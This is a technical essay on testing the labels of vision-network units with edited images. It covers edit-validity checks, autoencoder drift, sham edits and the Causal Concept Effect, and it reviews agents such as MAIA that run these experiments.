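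1. A language model reads the instruction and names the type of edit and the target object.
2. A detector, Moondream3, finds the target, and a segmentation model, SAM2, outlines it. For an insertion they work on the edited image, and otherwise on the source image. The method widens the resulting mask slightly.
3. The method matches distinctive points in the two images and warps the edited image to line up with the source, which corrects for small shifts.
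4. It marks a pixel as changed if the pixel fails either of two tests. One combines the difference in colour with the difference in gradient, meaning how sharply brightness changes at that point. The other uses the structural similarity index (SSIM).
5. It computes the share of changed pixels inside the mask and outside it. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside and less than 30% of those outside have changed.

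SSIM compares small windows around the same position in two images. Apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

SSIM = [2μₐμᵦ / (μₐ² + μᵦ²)] × [2σₐᵦ / (σₐ² + σᵦ²)]

where μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance and σₐᵦ the covariance between the windows. Identical windows score 1. Now take a striped row with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and shift it by one pixel, to 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2. The means are equal, so the first factor is 1. Both variances are 0.09 and the covariance is −0.09, so the second factor is −1, and so is the SSIM. That is the lowest possible score, for stripes that nobody would call different. Without the alignment in step 3, a shift of a pixel or two could make much of an untouched background look edited.

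When an edit fails the check, EDCT retries it once, which fixes about 20% of the failures. The rest are excluded from scoring. Ding and colleagues don't report an overall pass rate, but they compared the check with two human judges on 128 edits. It agreed with one judge on 89.8% of the edits and the other on 95.3%, while the judges agreed with each other on 86.7%.

Those figures are encouraging, but they don't separate bad edits that the check accepted from good ones that it rejected. If the judges considered 90% of the edits valid, a check that accepted every edit would also agree with them 90% of the time.

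The thresholds are also loose for testing a unit. In an image of a million pixels with a mask covering 100,000, up to 270,000 pixels outside the mask may change. An edit that removes a steam train together with 50,000 pixels of rails would pass. So would one that replaces the train with a different steam train, because the check measures whether the masked pixels changed, not what they now show. This looseness matters less for EDCT's purpose. For example, it might replace a racket's strings with a solid surface and ask a vision-language model again which sport the picture shows, and a slightly different background will seldom change the answer. But a unit's activation is a continuous number, so any change in the background can affect it.

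When testing a unit, it would be safer to draw a separate mask around each co-occurring cue and strictly limit the share of pixels that may change within each mask. If the rival hypothesis is that the unit responds to rails, changes to the rails matter far more than changes to the sky.

Moving an object slightly can greatly change a pixel-by-pixel score, so Chen and colleagues instead compared the background and the untouched objects using features from DINOv3, a network trained without labels. Feature comparisons tolerate small shifts, but they may also miss slight changes in texture that a texture unit responds to. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) reports that current vision-language models also struggle to detect subtle changes. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) uses such a model only to locate the region that an edit should affect.

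### Changes that people overlook

Some editing faults are easy to see by comparing the two pictures. For example, *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor that beautified the people in one photograph and moved an elephant in another. Other faults change every pixel slightly and are much harder to notice.

Changes outside the edited region come mainly from the editor's autoencoder, which re-encodes the whole image. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured its effect with a network trained to recognise generated images. The network flagged 1% of real photographs as generated, and 91% after the photographs had passed through the autoencoder without any edit. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97% of the change in fine detail outside the edited region.

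Ordinary classifiers also react to traces of generation, though a network trained to find them is an extreme case. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) describes passing chest X-rays through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The results looked very similar to the originals, with a mean SSIM of 0.93, but a classifier's AUC for lung lesions (the chance that it scores a random X-ray with a lesion above a random one without) fell from 0.766 to 0.728. The autoencoder also scrambled almost all the text printed on the images, so a unit that responds to lettering could stop activating even when the edit was meant to change something else.

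Re-encoding an image with an autoencoder damages fine detail most. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), classifiers trained on re-encoded ImageNet photographs reached about 70% accuracy on unaltered ones, compared with 73.0% for classifiers trained on the originals. The gap was larger on test images that contained only fine detail, at about 37% compared with 51.6%. Results for the three autoencoders, including a recent one from the FLUX family, differed by less than one point in each test.

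Suppose a unit outputs 6.0 on the source image, 4.9 on a copy that has only passed through the autoencoder, and 4.6 on the edited image. The raw activation change is −1.4, but −1.1 of it comes from re-encoding. When the editor is a commercial service with a hidden autoencoder, a sham edit can replace the autoencoder-only copy as the comparison.

As with the colour shifts in inpainting, the damage grows with each edit. *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) encoded and decoded 179 images 25 times. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell by 12.5 decibels between the fifth and the last round, meaning the typical pixel error roughly quadrupled. Editing models add further drift even when told to keep the image unchanged. A researcher who wants one picture without the train and another without the rails should therefore make both from the source image, rather than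 make one from the other.

An edit can also change the size and position of objects. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (Zhao and Brown, 2026) lists unpredictable shifts and warps, distorted texture, invented content and lower resolution as the main faults of commercial editors in retouching tasks. If an editor stretches a photograph of 1,000 by 750 pixels into a square, round wheels become a third taller than they are wide. If it changes the field of view, some content at the border is lost, and warping the image cannot recover it.

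EDCT aligns a copy of the edited image for the check but gives the vision-language model the unaligned version, so the alignment doesn't protect the test from any of this. In a unit test, the vision model should receive the same image that passed the check.

### Pasting the edited region back

A better remedy is to paste only the edited region into the source image, as in an inpainting edit. This step can be applied to the output of any editor. One first resizes the edited image and aligns it with the source, then draws a mask that covers both the old object and whatever replaced it, and copies the masked pixels into the source.

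Nebioglu and colleagues tested this by restoring the original pixels around the generated content in inpainted photographs. Their network flagged 89% of the photographs before the restoration and 11% afterwards, although the generated content was the same. Restoring the pixels also reduced the perceptual distance from the original, from 0.190 to 0.089 for photographs of faces.

The seam that pasting can leave had little effect on the network in this experiment, and softening it made no clear difference. That result may not hold for a unit that responds to edges. Misalignment is more serious. If the edited image has shifted by three pixels, a rail four pixels wide no longer lines up with its continuation at the mask's border. Even after pasting, the pixels inside the mask have been through the autoencoder.

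Libman and colleagues undo drift without a mask by comparing the latents before and after the edit at several levels of detail and reverting every difference below a threshold. Their method assumes that intended changes are strong and concentrated while drift is weak and widespread. That may well hold for removing a locomotive, but the changes from removing thin smoke could fall below the threshold. They warn that the method can produce ghosting if the editor has shifted the image.

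### A shadow without a person

So far, "the rest" has meant everything outside the object, but it is not obvious whether an object's shadow belongs to the object or to the rest. If someone removes a person from a picture of a sunny pavement and leaves the shadow, the edit is local but the picture is impossible. Removing the shadow too makes the picture plausible, but then two things have changed.

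As with a steam train and its smoke, the choice depends on the hypothesis. If the shadow itself might drive the unit, it has to stay. Take a unit labelled "person" that gives these invented activations:

| Image | Activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Person and shadow (source) | 6.0 | |
| Shadow only | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Person only | 1.1 | −4.9 |
| Neither | 0.7 | −5.3 |

The plausible edit, which removes both, seems to confirm the label. The local edits reveal that the unit responds to the shadow.

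If the question is whether the unit distinguishes streets with people from empty streets, whether by bodies or by shadows, a leftover shadow is a flaw because it is still evidence of a person. Removing both the person and the shadow is the right edit, but it supports a broader label that covers both. A shadow without a source may also affect the vision model in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. Removing only the shadow helps by showing whether one kind of mismatch changes the unit's response.

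EDCT favours plausible pictures, and its prompt for writing instructions requires physically possible results. One example in the prompt, in which headphones replace a stethoscope, specifies realistic shadows on the doctor's coat. A new shadow outside the mask counts as an unintended change, and a limit of 30% allows for it. A stricter limit would reject more of the realistic edits, while a looser one would accept more damage to the rails. One way to avoid this trade-off is to decide before the edit which traces may change, add them to the mask and apply a strict limit to the rest.

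### What the discarded edits have in common

Researchers discard images that fail either check, and some kinds of edit fail more often than others. Chen and colleagues found that Google's editor Nano Banana did fairly well at changing colours and materials but poorly at moving objects or changing their number. Other editors behaved similarly. If researchers test hundreds of units and drop those without enough valid edits, the share of confirmed labels mostly reflects concepts that are easy to edit.

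The same thing happens within one concept. A set of 100 steam train photographs might include 60 taken in open country and 40 in crowded stations. Removing the train might lower the unit's activation by an average of 5.0 in the country scenes but only 1.0 in the station scenes, where other things also excite the unit. If 54 of the country edits and only 10 of the station edits pass the checks, the average drop over the accepted images is (54 × 5.0 + 10 × 1.0) / 64, or about 4.4, compared with 3.4 over all 100 photographs. Weighting the average drop for each kind of scene by that scene's original share recovers the 3.4, provided that the ten station scenes that passed resemble the thirty that didn't.

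The presence check can add bias. A vision-language model is most likely to report a missing object when the surroundings strongly suggest it, so the check tends to discard successful removals from the scenes with the strongest co-occurring cues. These images would best show whether the unit responds to the cues. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) handles such cases more usefully. It inpaints objects out of photographs to find scenes where the model under study still detects the missing object from context alone.

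Using a model to filter out failed edits biases the results most when that model shares its image encoder with the model under test. If a unit stays active after an object has been successfully removed, the checking model may also still detect the object, and the filter then discards the image. This removes evidence against the unit's label while keeping the images where activation fell, which support it. Checking with an unrelated model avoids this problem. Reporting how many edits failed for each concept and type of scene lets readers judge how much the remaining biases could matter.

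## Measuring the change in activation

Each edit that passes the checks gives a pair of activations, one for the source image and one for the edited image. A single pair is weak evidence because the change in activation depends on the scene and on the random noise the editor started from. Even an average over many pairs can mislead, because almost any disturbance to the images that activate a unit most strongly tends to lower its activation.

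### Averaging over images and repeated edits

The mean paired change is the average of the activation changes over all source images.

Subtracting a unit's activations within each pair of original and edited images cancels much of the difference between scenes. Suppose a unit outputs 9.0 for a train in a station and 5.0 for a train in a field. If removing the train lowers these outputs to 5.0 and 1.0, the change is 4.0 in both scenes.

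When the editor makes several versions of each picture, one should average the versions first, so that every source image counts once. All versions of a photograph share its scene and are not independent evidence. Let s_between be the standard deviation of the true change across source images, and s_within the standard deviation across repeated edits of one image. With m edits for each of n images, the standard error of the mean is

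standard error = √(s_between²/n + s_within²/(n × m))

Suppose s_between is 2.0 and s_within is 1.0. Fifty edits give a standard error of 0.65 if they are made to ten photographs, five edits each, and 0.32 if each is made to a different photograph. Adding photographs is therefore usually better than repeating edits, but a few repeated edits are needed to tell how much of the spread comes from the editor.

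### Percentages and standard deviations

A change of −5.0 may be large for one unit and small for another. One remedy is to divide the change by the source activation, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did to report relative changes. A fall from 8.0 to 3.0 is then a relative change of −62.5%.

Percentage changes can mislead when the source activation is close to zero. Suppose an edit lowers the activation from 10.0 to 5.0 on one image and raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 on another. The percentage changes are −50% and +200%, which average +75%, even though the activation fell by 2.3 on average. Dividing the mean change by the mean source activation gives a more sensible −45%. Percentages are a poor measure for edits that insert a concept, because the source activation is usually near zero. Activations can also be negative before a ReLU, in which case a rise from −0.5 to 0.5 is calculated as −200%.

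Dividing the change by the unit's standard deviation over a large set of images avoids these problems and allows comparisons between units, but the result depends on which images are in the set. A unit that outputs 10 for steam trains and 0 for everything else has a standard deviation of about 1.0 if 1% of the images show steam trains, and 4.3 if 25% do. Removing the train is a change of −10 standard deviations in the first case and −2.3 in the second. Reporting the raw activations as well lets readers convert the result.

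### Why top images exaggerate the drop

Researchers usually choose source images from those that activate a unit most. Suppose the unit's activation averages 5.0 across photographs of steam trains. Its activation for each photograph also depends on incidental details, such as the camera angle, the light on the boiler or the grain of the gravel. In the top photographs, most of these details happen to raise the activation. If those photographs average 8.0, the details account for 3.0 of it.

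An editor that regenerates the image redraws many of these details, and the new versions are unlikely to activate the unit as strongly. If half of the advantage disappears, the activation falls to 6.5 with the train still in place. This is regression to the mean. With insertion edits, activations tend to rise instead because the images were chosen for their low activations, and a unit at zero after a ReLU cannot fall.

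A high starting activation makes a drop more likely for reasons unrelated to the label, but doesn't guarantee one. For one neuron that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested on highly activating images, the activation rose in one of six pictures, even though the removals largely succeeded. Choosing source images by what they show, for instance by taking a random sample of steam train photographs, avoids much of this bias toward a drop, but some of those photographs may hardly activate the unit, which leaves little room for a drop.

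### Sham edits and control masks

A sham edit is a control edit made by the same tool that leaves the hypothesized concept in place. It estimates how much the activation would have changed anyway:

adjusted effect = mean change under the concept edit − mean change under the sham edit

Here are invented activations for four top images of a steam train unit:

| Source image | Source | Train removed | Sham edit | Change after removal | Change after sham | Adjusted effect |
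|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | −5.4 | −1.8 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 6.6 | −6.2 | −1.8 | −4.4 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 5.6 | −5.2 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| Mean | 8.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | −5.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

Nearly a third of the raw drop also occurs when the train stays. The adjusted effect has a standard error of about 0.5 (last column), so chance variation between photographs probably doesn't explain the rest of the drop. The source activation cancels out of the calculation, leaving 3.0 − 6.5. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), a study of brain responses, makes this kind of comparison directly. It compares a picture that a diffusion model reconstructed from its original features with one reconstructed from altered features, so the generator affects both.

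The subtraction assumes the tool's side effects are equally large in both edits. This assumption fails when a unit's activation reaches zero, because the ReLU hides any further fall. For example, if a source activation of 2.0 falls to 0.5 after the sham edit and to 0 after the removal, the adjusted effect is only −0.5.

The adjusted effect can also depend on the choice of sham edit. Removing a tree about the same size as the train introduces damage from the editor's autoencoder but leaves the train's details mostly unchanged. Replacing the train with another steam train of the same type redraws those details, though the new train may be a less typical example. If the two sham edits give different results, it is better to report both adjusted effects than to pick one.

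For masked edits, a simpler option is a control mask, which covers an unrelated region of the same size and shape. The region should contain a similar amount of detail, since a patch of empty sky is too easy to replace. Its position should be fixed before anyone measures the unit's activation. Placing the patch where it leaves the activation highest, as in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, would make it a poor control because the concept's effect would look as large as possible.

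The mildest sham edit is to run the editor with no change specified. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) gives this a formal basis in Judea Pearl's theory of causation, where setting a variable to the value it already has must leave everything else unchanged. This property is called composition. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures violations as the pixel distance between an image and its supposedly unchanged copy. For a unit, one would measure the difference in activation instead, since a small difference in pixels can still affect a sensitive unit.

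The composition score measures how well an editor preserves an image when instructed to change nothing. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that even a perfect score doesn't show that the editor can remove anything. An editor may also alter an image less when instructed to change nothing than when instructed to replace something, so this sham edit can underestimate the side effects of a real removal.

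Sham edits are especially useful when a researcher reports the largest effect among many edits. The maximum tends to grow with the number of edits, even if none of the concepts matters, so the fair comparison is the maximum over an equal number of sham edits. *OCCAM* (2026), which explains classifiers by removing the regions that show named concepts, reports both the typical and the largest drop in the predicted class's score. It includes a check that inpainting artefacts do not cause the drops.

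### The Causal Concept Effect

Averaging over edited pairs estimates a quantity that Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined for classifiers. For a concept C, which is either present (1) or absent (0), and a model output f, the effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means making the concept present and leaving everything else unchanged. Without "do", the formula would compare photographs that happen to contain the concept with photographs that don't.

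These two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a unit outputs 6.0 when rails are visible and 0 otherwise, and rails appear in 90% of photographs with trains and 5% of those without. The unit's mean activation is 5.4 with trains and 0.3 without, a difference of 5.1. But adding or removing only the train doesn't change the unit's output, so the train's causal effect is zero.

CaCE subtracts a unit's activation with the concept absent from its activation with the concept present, so a unit that the concept excites has a positive CaCE and a negative activation change after removal. CaCE also averages over all images, whether or not they originally contained the concept. Suppose removing trains lowers a unit's activation by 5.0, adding them to other scenes raises it by 2.0, and one photograph in ten contains a train. The CaCE is 0.1 × 5.0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.3. Using only removals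 would give 5.0, which is the effect in scenes where trains normally appear.

Goyal and colleagues computed the exact effect where they controlled how the images were made. Elsewhere they used a variational autoencoder that draws an image from a compressed description, a class label and a switch for the concept. They tried two versions:

- Dec-CaCE draws two images from the same random description, one with the switch on and one with it off, and compares the classifier's outputs.
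- EncDec-CaCE encodes a real photograph, flips the switch, draws the altered image and compares it with the photograph.

One test used pictures of a single bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept was the bar's colour. Another pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The percentages below show how often the concept (red, or the pasted object) appeared in each of the two classes:

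| Images | Exact effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Difference without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

In the first row, the classifier ignores colour, but comparing unedited images still suggests an effect. Dec-CaCE stays close to the exact value throughout, while EncDec-CaCE finds only about half of the larger effects. One possible reason is that the encoded description still contains traces of the concept, so flipping the switch doesn't fully remove it. EncDec-CaCE also compares a real photograph with a generated image, so the autoencoder affects only one of the two images. But Dec-CaCE cannot show what happens in a particular photograph, so it can't be used for a test on chosen source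 images.

On photographs of faces, the estimated effects of blond hair on a gender classifier were close to those from StarGAN, another image generator. This is weaker support than the tests with exact values, because both methods could make the same mistakes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder can learn correlations between the concepts it is meant to separate, for instance by generating cars instead of bicycles.

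They also propose a test much like a sham edit. They randomly assigned a meaningless yes-or-no label to coloured handwritten digits and estimated its effect at 0.003. In a companion test, they changed the digit itself, which should have a strong effect, and measured 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Failing such a test casts serious doubt on an estimate, but an estimate that passes may still be wrong, partly because the random label calls for no visible change and so cannot reproduce the damage done by removing a large object.

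### Varying the strength of an edit

Comparing images with and without a concept doesn't show how a model's response changes in between. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), Penzel and Denzler change a property in small steps and record the model's output at each one. They use an editor built on InstructPix2Pix, keeping its image scale fixed and raising its text scale to strengthen the effect of the instruction. To darken a dog's fur, they use the instruction "change the fur color to black" and raise the text scale from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which produces 92 images.

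Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average steepness of the output F over all N pictures:

score = (1/N) × Σ |slope of F at picture x|

The estimated slope at each picture is half the difference between the next output and the previous one. At either end of the series, it is the difference from the only neighbour. For the outputs 6.0, 5.8, 4.0, 1.4 and 1.0, the slopes are −0.2, −1.0, −2.2, −1.5 and −0.4. The score is the mean of their absolute values, 5.3/5 = 1.06. The outputs 2.0, 5.0, 6.0, 5.0 and 2.0 score 2.0, even though the first and last are the same.

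Penzel and Denzler found such a reversal when they photographed toy animals on a turntable. CLIP matched the picture to its correct name best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. After a full turn, the animal is back where it started, so comparing only the first and last pictures would show no effect.

Random fluctuations can also produce a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the original order gives an unusual score. A smooth response typically scores lower than its shuffled versions, because shuffling puts very different values next to each other. The test needs more than five outputs to reach their significance threshold of 0.01. Five outputs have only 120 possible orders, and the reverse order always gives the same score as the original, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/120, or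 about 0.017.

### What the graded edits revealed

The main experiment used three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. Darkening a light dog's fur reversed the predictions of both biased networks but not that of the unbiased one. The scores for this change were 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the biased networks and 0.0099 in the unbiased one, while the scores for darkening the background were at most 0.0006.

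The small gap between 0.0099 and 0.0109 shows a weakness of the score, which alone cannot distinguish a wavering output from a reversed prediction. When an output moves steadily in one direction over many pictures, the score is roughly the total change divided by the number of pictures. A full swing from 0 to 1 over 92 pictures gives about 0.011, which matches the biased networks. A steady rise that stopped before the decision threshold of 0.5 could give only about 0.005, so the unbiased network's output probably wavered. A plot of the outputs shows the difference. The networks were easier to tell apart when the scores were averaged over all dark cats in the test set, which gave 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

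Another experiment blended colourful patches into images of melanoma, a skin cancer, with increasing opacity. A ResNet-18 trained on images where such patches appeared only with harmless moles scored 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for one trained without patches. On average, the first model's prediction switched to "harmless" as the patches became opaque. The patches were added without a generative model, so hidden changes elsewhere in the image cannot explain the result.

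Penzel and Denzler also tested whether the score could predict which fur edits would change a network's output. For the biased networks, its predictions were correct in 84.3% and 82.2% of cases, compared with 67.7% and 67.1% for the best heat-map method. The comparison favours their score because they compute it from the outputs, whereas the heat maps show only where in the image the evidence lies.

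The editor was less reliable for backgrounds. In one failure, it changed the animal more than the background, and in another it replaced the animal. Penzel and Denzler switched to a formula that darkens or brightens pixels near the image border. Even for fur, some animals changed at much lower text scales than others, so a scale of 6 does not produce the same amount of black fur in every picture.

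### Graded edits for a single unit

All these experiments measured model outputs. Applying the method to a unit means replacing F with the unit's activation and dividing the score by the unit's standard deviation, because activations don't share a scale from 0 to 1. The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the change. Any conclusion about the label depends on that direction, so the researcher should also report the signed change between the first and last pictures.

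It is better to plot activation against how much of the concept each picture shows, such as the average darkness of the fur or the area covered by smoke, than against the text scale. This also makes different photographs comparable. Whole objects are harder to vary gradually, since a train may stay intact up to one setting and vanish at the next, or pass through distorted shapes that resemble neither a train nor an empty track. Activations on those intermediate pictures show how the unit responds to distorted trains, not how it responds to a smaller amount of the concept.

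Graded edits need graded sham edits for comparison. A higher text scale can disturb the rest of the scene more, so a unit's activation may decline smoothly and pass the shuffle test even if the unit doesn't respond to the concept. In the cat and dog experiment, even the tiny background effects were statistically significant. Running an unrelated instruction, such as one that recolours a distant barn, at the same text scales gives a second curve. Subtracting the sham edit's change in activation from the concept edit's change at each text scale gives the adjusted effect at that scale.

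## What edits have shown about neurons and brain responses

Researchers have used edited images in two ways when labelling units: to search for a label and to test one they already had. MAIA, the system that Rott Shaham and colleagues built in 2024, mainly does the first. A vision-language model, GPT-4V, writes a short program, runs it on a neuron, looks at the resulting pictures and activations, and writes the next program. Its programs can use these tools:

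- a search for the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most
- an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5
- an image editor, InstructPix2Pix
- a second copy of GPT-4V, which describes pictures without knowing the current hypotheses

The editing tool generates a picture from a text prompt and then edits it according to an instruction. The source images are therefore generated pictures, not the photographs that excite the neuron most. This avoids much of the drop in activation that comes from starting with those photographs, but a generated picture may excite the neuron only weakly.

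### From formal clothes to a bow tie

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes an experiment on a neuron that responded most strongly to images of people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes. It then added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's response rose.

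The chin was there before and after the edit, so its presence alone can't explain the rise. The result fits "neckties", but also "bow ties" and "something dark below a chin". Adding a necktie, a scarf and a necklace to the same face, one at a time, would help separate these explanations. The experiment is an illustration and doesn't average over many faces. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe the experiments on their project page as excerpts meant to demonstrate the tools.

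MAIA's instructions tell it to update its hypotheses only if the activations are higher than in previous experiments. This suits a search for the image that activates a unit most, but it limits what MAIA can learn from edits. If replacing a tie with a plain shirt hardly lowers the activation, that is good evidence against the hypothesis that the unit responds to neckties. MAIA would ignore this evidence if it followed the instruction literally.

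### Labels from MAIA and from people

Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA label 100 units in each of three models: ResNet-152, a convolutional network; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and the image encoder of CLIP. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, an older method that describes the images that most activate a unit, without running experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the units, using MAIA's tools.

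To score the labels, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven pictures that should excite the unit and seven that should not, based on each label. For each unit, this gave 42 pictures from the three labels together. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. A good label should pick out the pictures that activate the unit strongly. These are the mean activations on the best-fitting pictures:

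| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models and came close to the researchers on two. The last column covers fewer units, so small differences from it mean little. The averages also combine layers with very different results. In the last stage of ResNet-152, pictures matched to MAIA's labels had a mean activation of 7.10, compared with 1.74 for the worst-fitting pictures. In the first residual stage, the figures were 0.78 and 0.69, so the labels there barely predicted activation.

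The scoring used newly generated pictures, not edited ones, so a label could score well by naming something that usually appears with the true cause in such pictures. For example, "steam train" would score well for a unit that detects rails, because generated pictures of steam trains usually include rails.

### Neurons with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain what a real neuron responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore also built 85 synthetic neurons, using an object detector called Grounding DINO and the segmentation model SAM. A synthetic neuron outputs the detector's confidence that a chosen concept is in the picture. There are three types:

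- Single-concept neurons respond to one thing, such as stripes.
- Either-or neurons respond to two unrelated things, such as a truck or a train. If both are in view, the output is the mean of the two confidences.
- Conditional neurons respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

The last two types show why edits are useful but can also be confusing. The conditional neuron's top images all show a dog on a leash, and the active region covers the dog, so "dog" looks like the right label. Removing the leash would reduce the output to zero, revealing that the neuron also requires a leash. If the either-or neuron receives an image containing a truck with a confidence of 0.8 and a train with 0.4, its output is 0.6. Removing the train would raise the output to 0.8, even though the neuron detects trains.

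Ten people judged each pair of descriptions against the true label. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials, the researchers' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to the researchers' in 53%. The last result is effectively a tie, because it comes from only about 21 neurons, or roughly 210 judgments. Sampling error is then about 7 percentage points either way, far more than the 0.1 points reported. The percentages also combine all three types of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found the condition in a conditional neuron.

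Synthetic neurons can detect only what Grounding DINO can find. Real neurons may respond to edges, or to a radial pattern shared by flowers and bicycle wheels, and the synthetic set has no neurons like these.

### How much the editor contributed

To find out which tools mattered, Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA with some of them removed or changed, on the quarter of units that the researchers had labelled. The scores are again mean activations on the best-fitting pictures:

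| Tools available | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ImageNet images, no generated pictures | 3.53 | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Generated pictures (Stable Diffusion 1.5), no top images | 3.56 | 1.98 | 3.62 |
| DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion | 4.64 | 1.88 | 4.34 |

None of these settings tests the editing tool on its own. Removing generated pictures presumably removes edited ones too, since the editing tool starts by generating a picture, so the gain for CLIP in the second row could come from either. Testing a version of MAIA that could generate pictures but not edit them would settle this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

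MAIA scored highest with DALL-E 3 on two of the three models, which suggests that faulty pictures had lowered its scores. InstructPix2Pix had trouble with changes described relative to other objects in the scene, and with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. Tests of units often need such unusual changes. Failed edits sometimes led MAIA to a wrong label, even though its instructions specified replacements rather than removals.

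MAIA also tended to settle on a label too early. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of that neuron's top images, then chose an overly specific label based on that picture without further tests.

The labels can still be useful. In another experiment, Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. The test pictures paired the breeds with different backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the last layer and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a single breed on any background. A new classifier using only these 22 reached 83.7% accuracy on the test pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 neurons that a standard statistical method selected using the same unbalanced data. MAIA must have separated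 dogs from backgrounds fairly well, but it could do this by generating pictures of each breed in several places as well as by editing pictures.

### Later agents

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a model's outputs. Its agent, SAIA, looks for attributes that change how strongly a model detects an object. One of SAIA's six actions is editing an image, for example to change the colour of a suit. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, it generates two new sets of images, one with the attribute and one without, and checks whether the model's detection scores differ. If they don't differ enough, it starts another round of experiments.

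The final check therefore compares two sets of unedited pictures. Everything except the object and the attribute may vary between the sets, which tests whether the conclusion holds across many scenes. But this loses the main advantage of an edited pair, which is that the rest of the scene stays the same. If most of the pictures "with a classroom" also contain children, the check can't show which of the two the model relies on.

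Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with 18 types of built-in dependencies. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for an attribute. For example, a bird detector might give its full score only when the bird is on a beach. They resemble the conditional synthetic neurons, except that the attribute weakens or strengthens the response instead of switching it on and off.

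OpenMAIA (2025), a version of MAIA based on open-source models, also has editing among its tools, according to Zaigrajew and colleagues. They regard such agents as complex and hard to interpret. Their own method, LINE, edits images only as a check after it has searched for a label.

### Removing the labelled concept

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested neurons in the last averaged layer of a ResNet-50 trained on scene photographs. They took validation photographs that strongly activated a neuron, used Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to remove the concept named in the neuron's label, and compared the neuron's activation before and after the edit. Removing a volcano brought the activation of neuron 1564 close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for neuron 549. Altering or removing a barometer lowered the activation of a third neuron.

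These are strong results for the neurons shown. If neuron 549 responded mainly to rails or smoke, and those had stayed in the picture, its activation should not have fallen so far. But the study describes the tested neurons only as "a random subset" and doesn't report how many there were or how far their activations fell on average. Readers therefore can't tell whether near-zero activations are typical or the best cases from a larger set.

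The additional examples are more mixed. The editor failed to remove the concept from two pictures for neuron 168 and one for neuron 1099. For neuron 489, it also altered unrelated content, and the activation rose in one picture. The problem with changed resolutions appeared when the researchers edited more images. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that an unexpected result could come from a wrong label or a faulty edit. They don't describe any sham edits, which would help to distinguish between these causes.

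Some labels are also much easier to test than others. A steam train is a single object with a clear outline, so an editor can remove it from an image. LINE labelled another neuron "aquatic biome", and the only definite thing an editor could remove to test that label is the whole scene.

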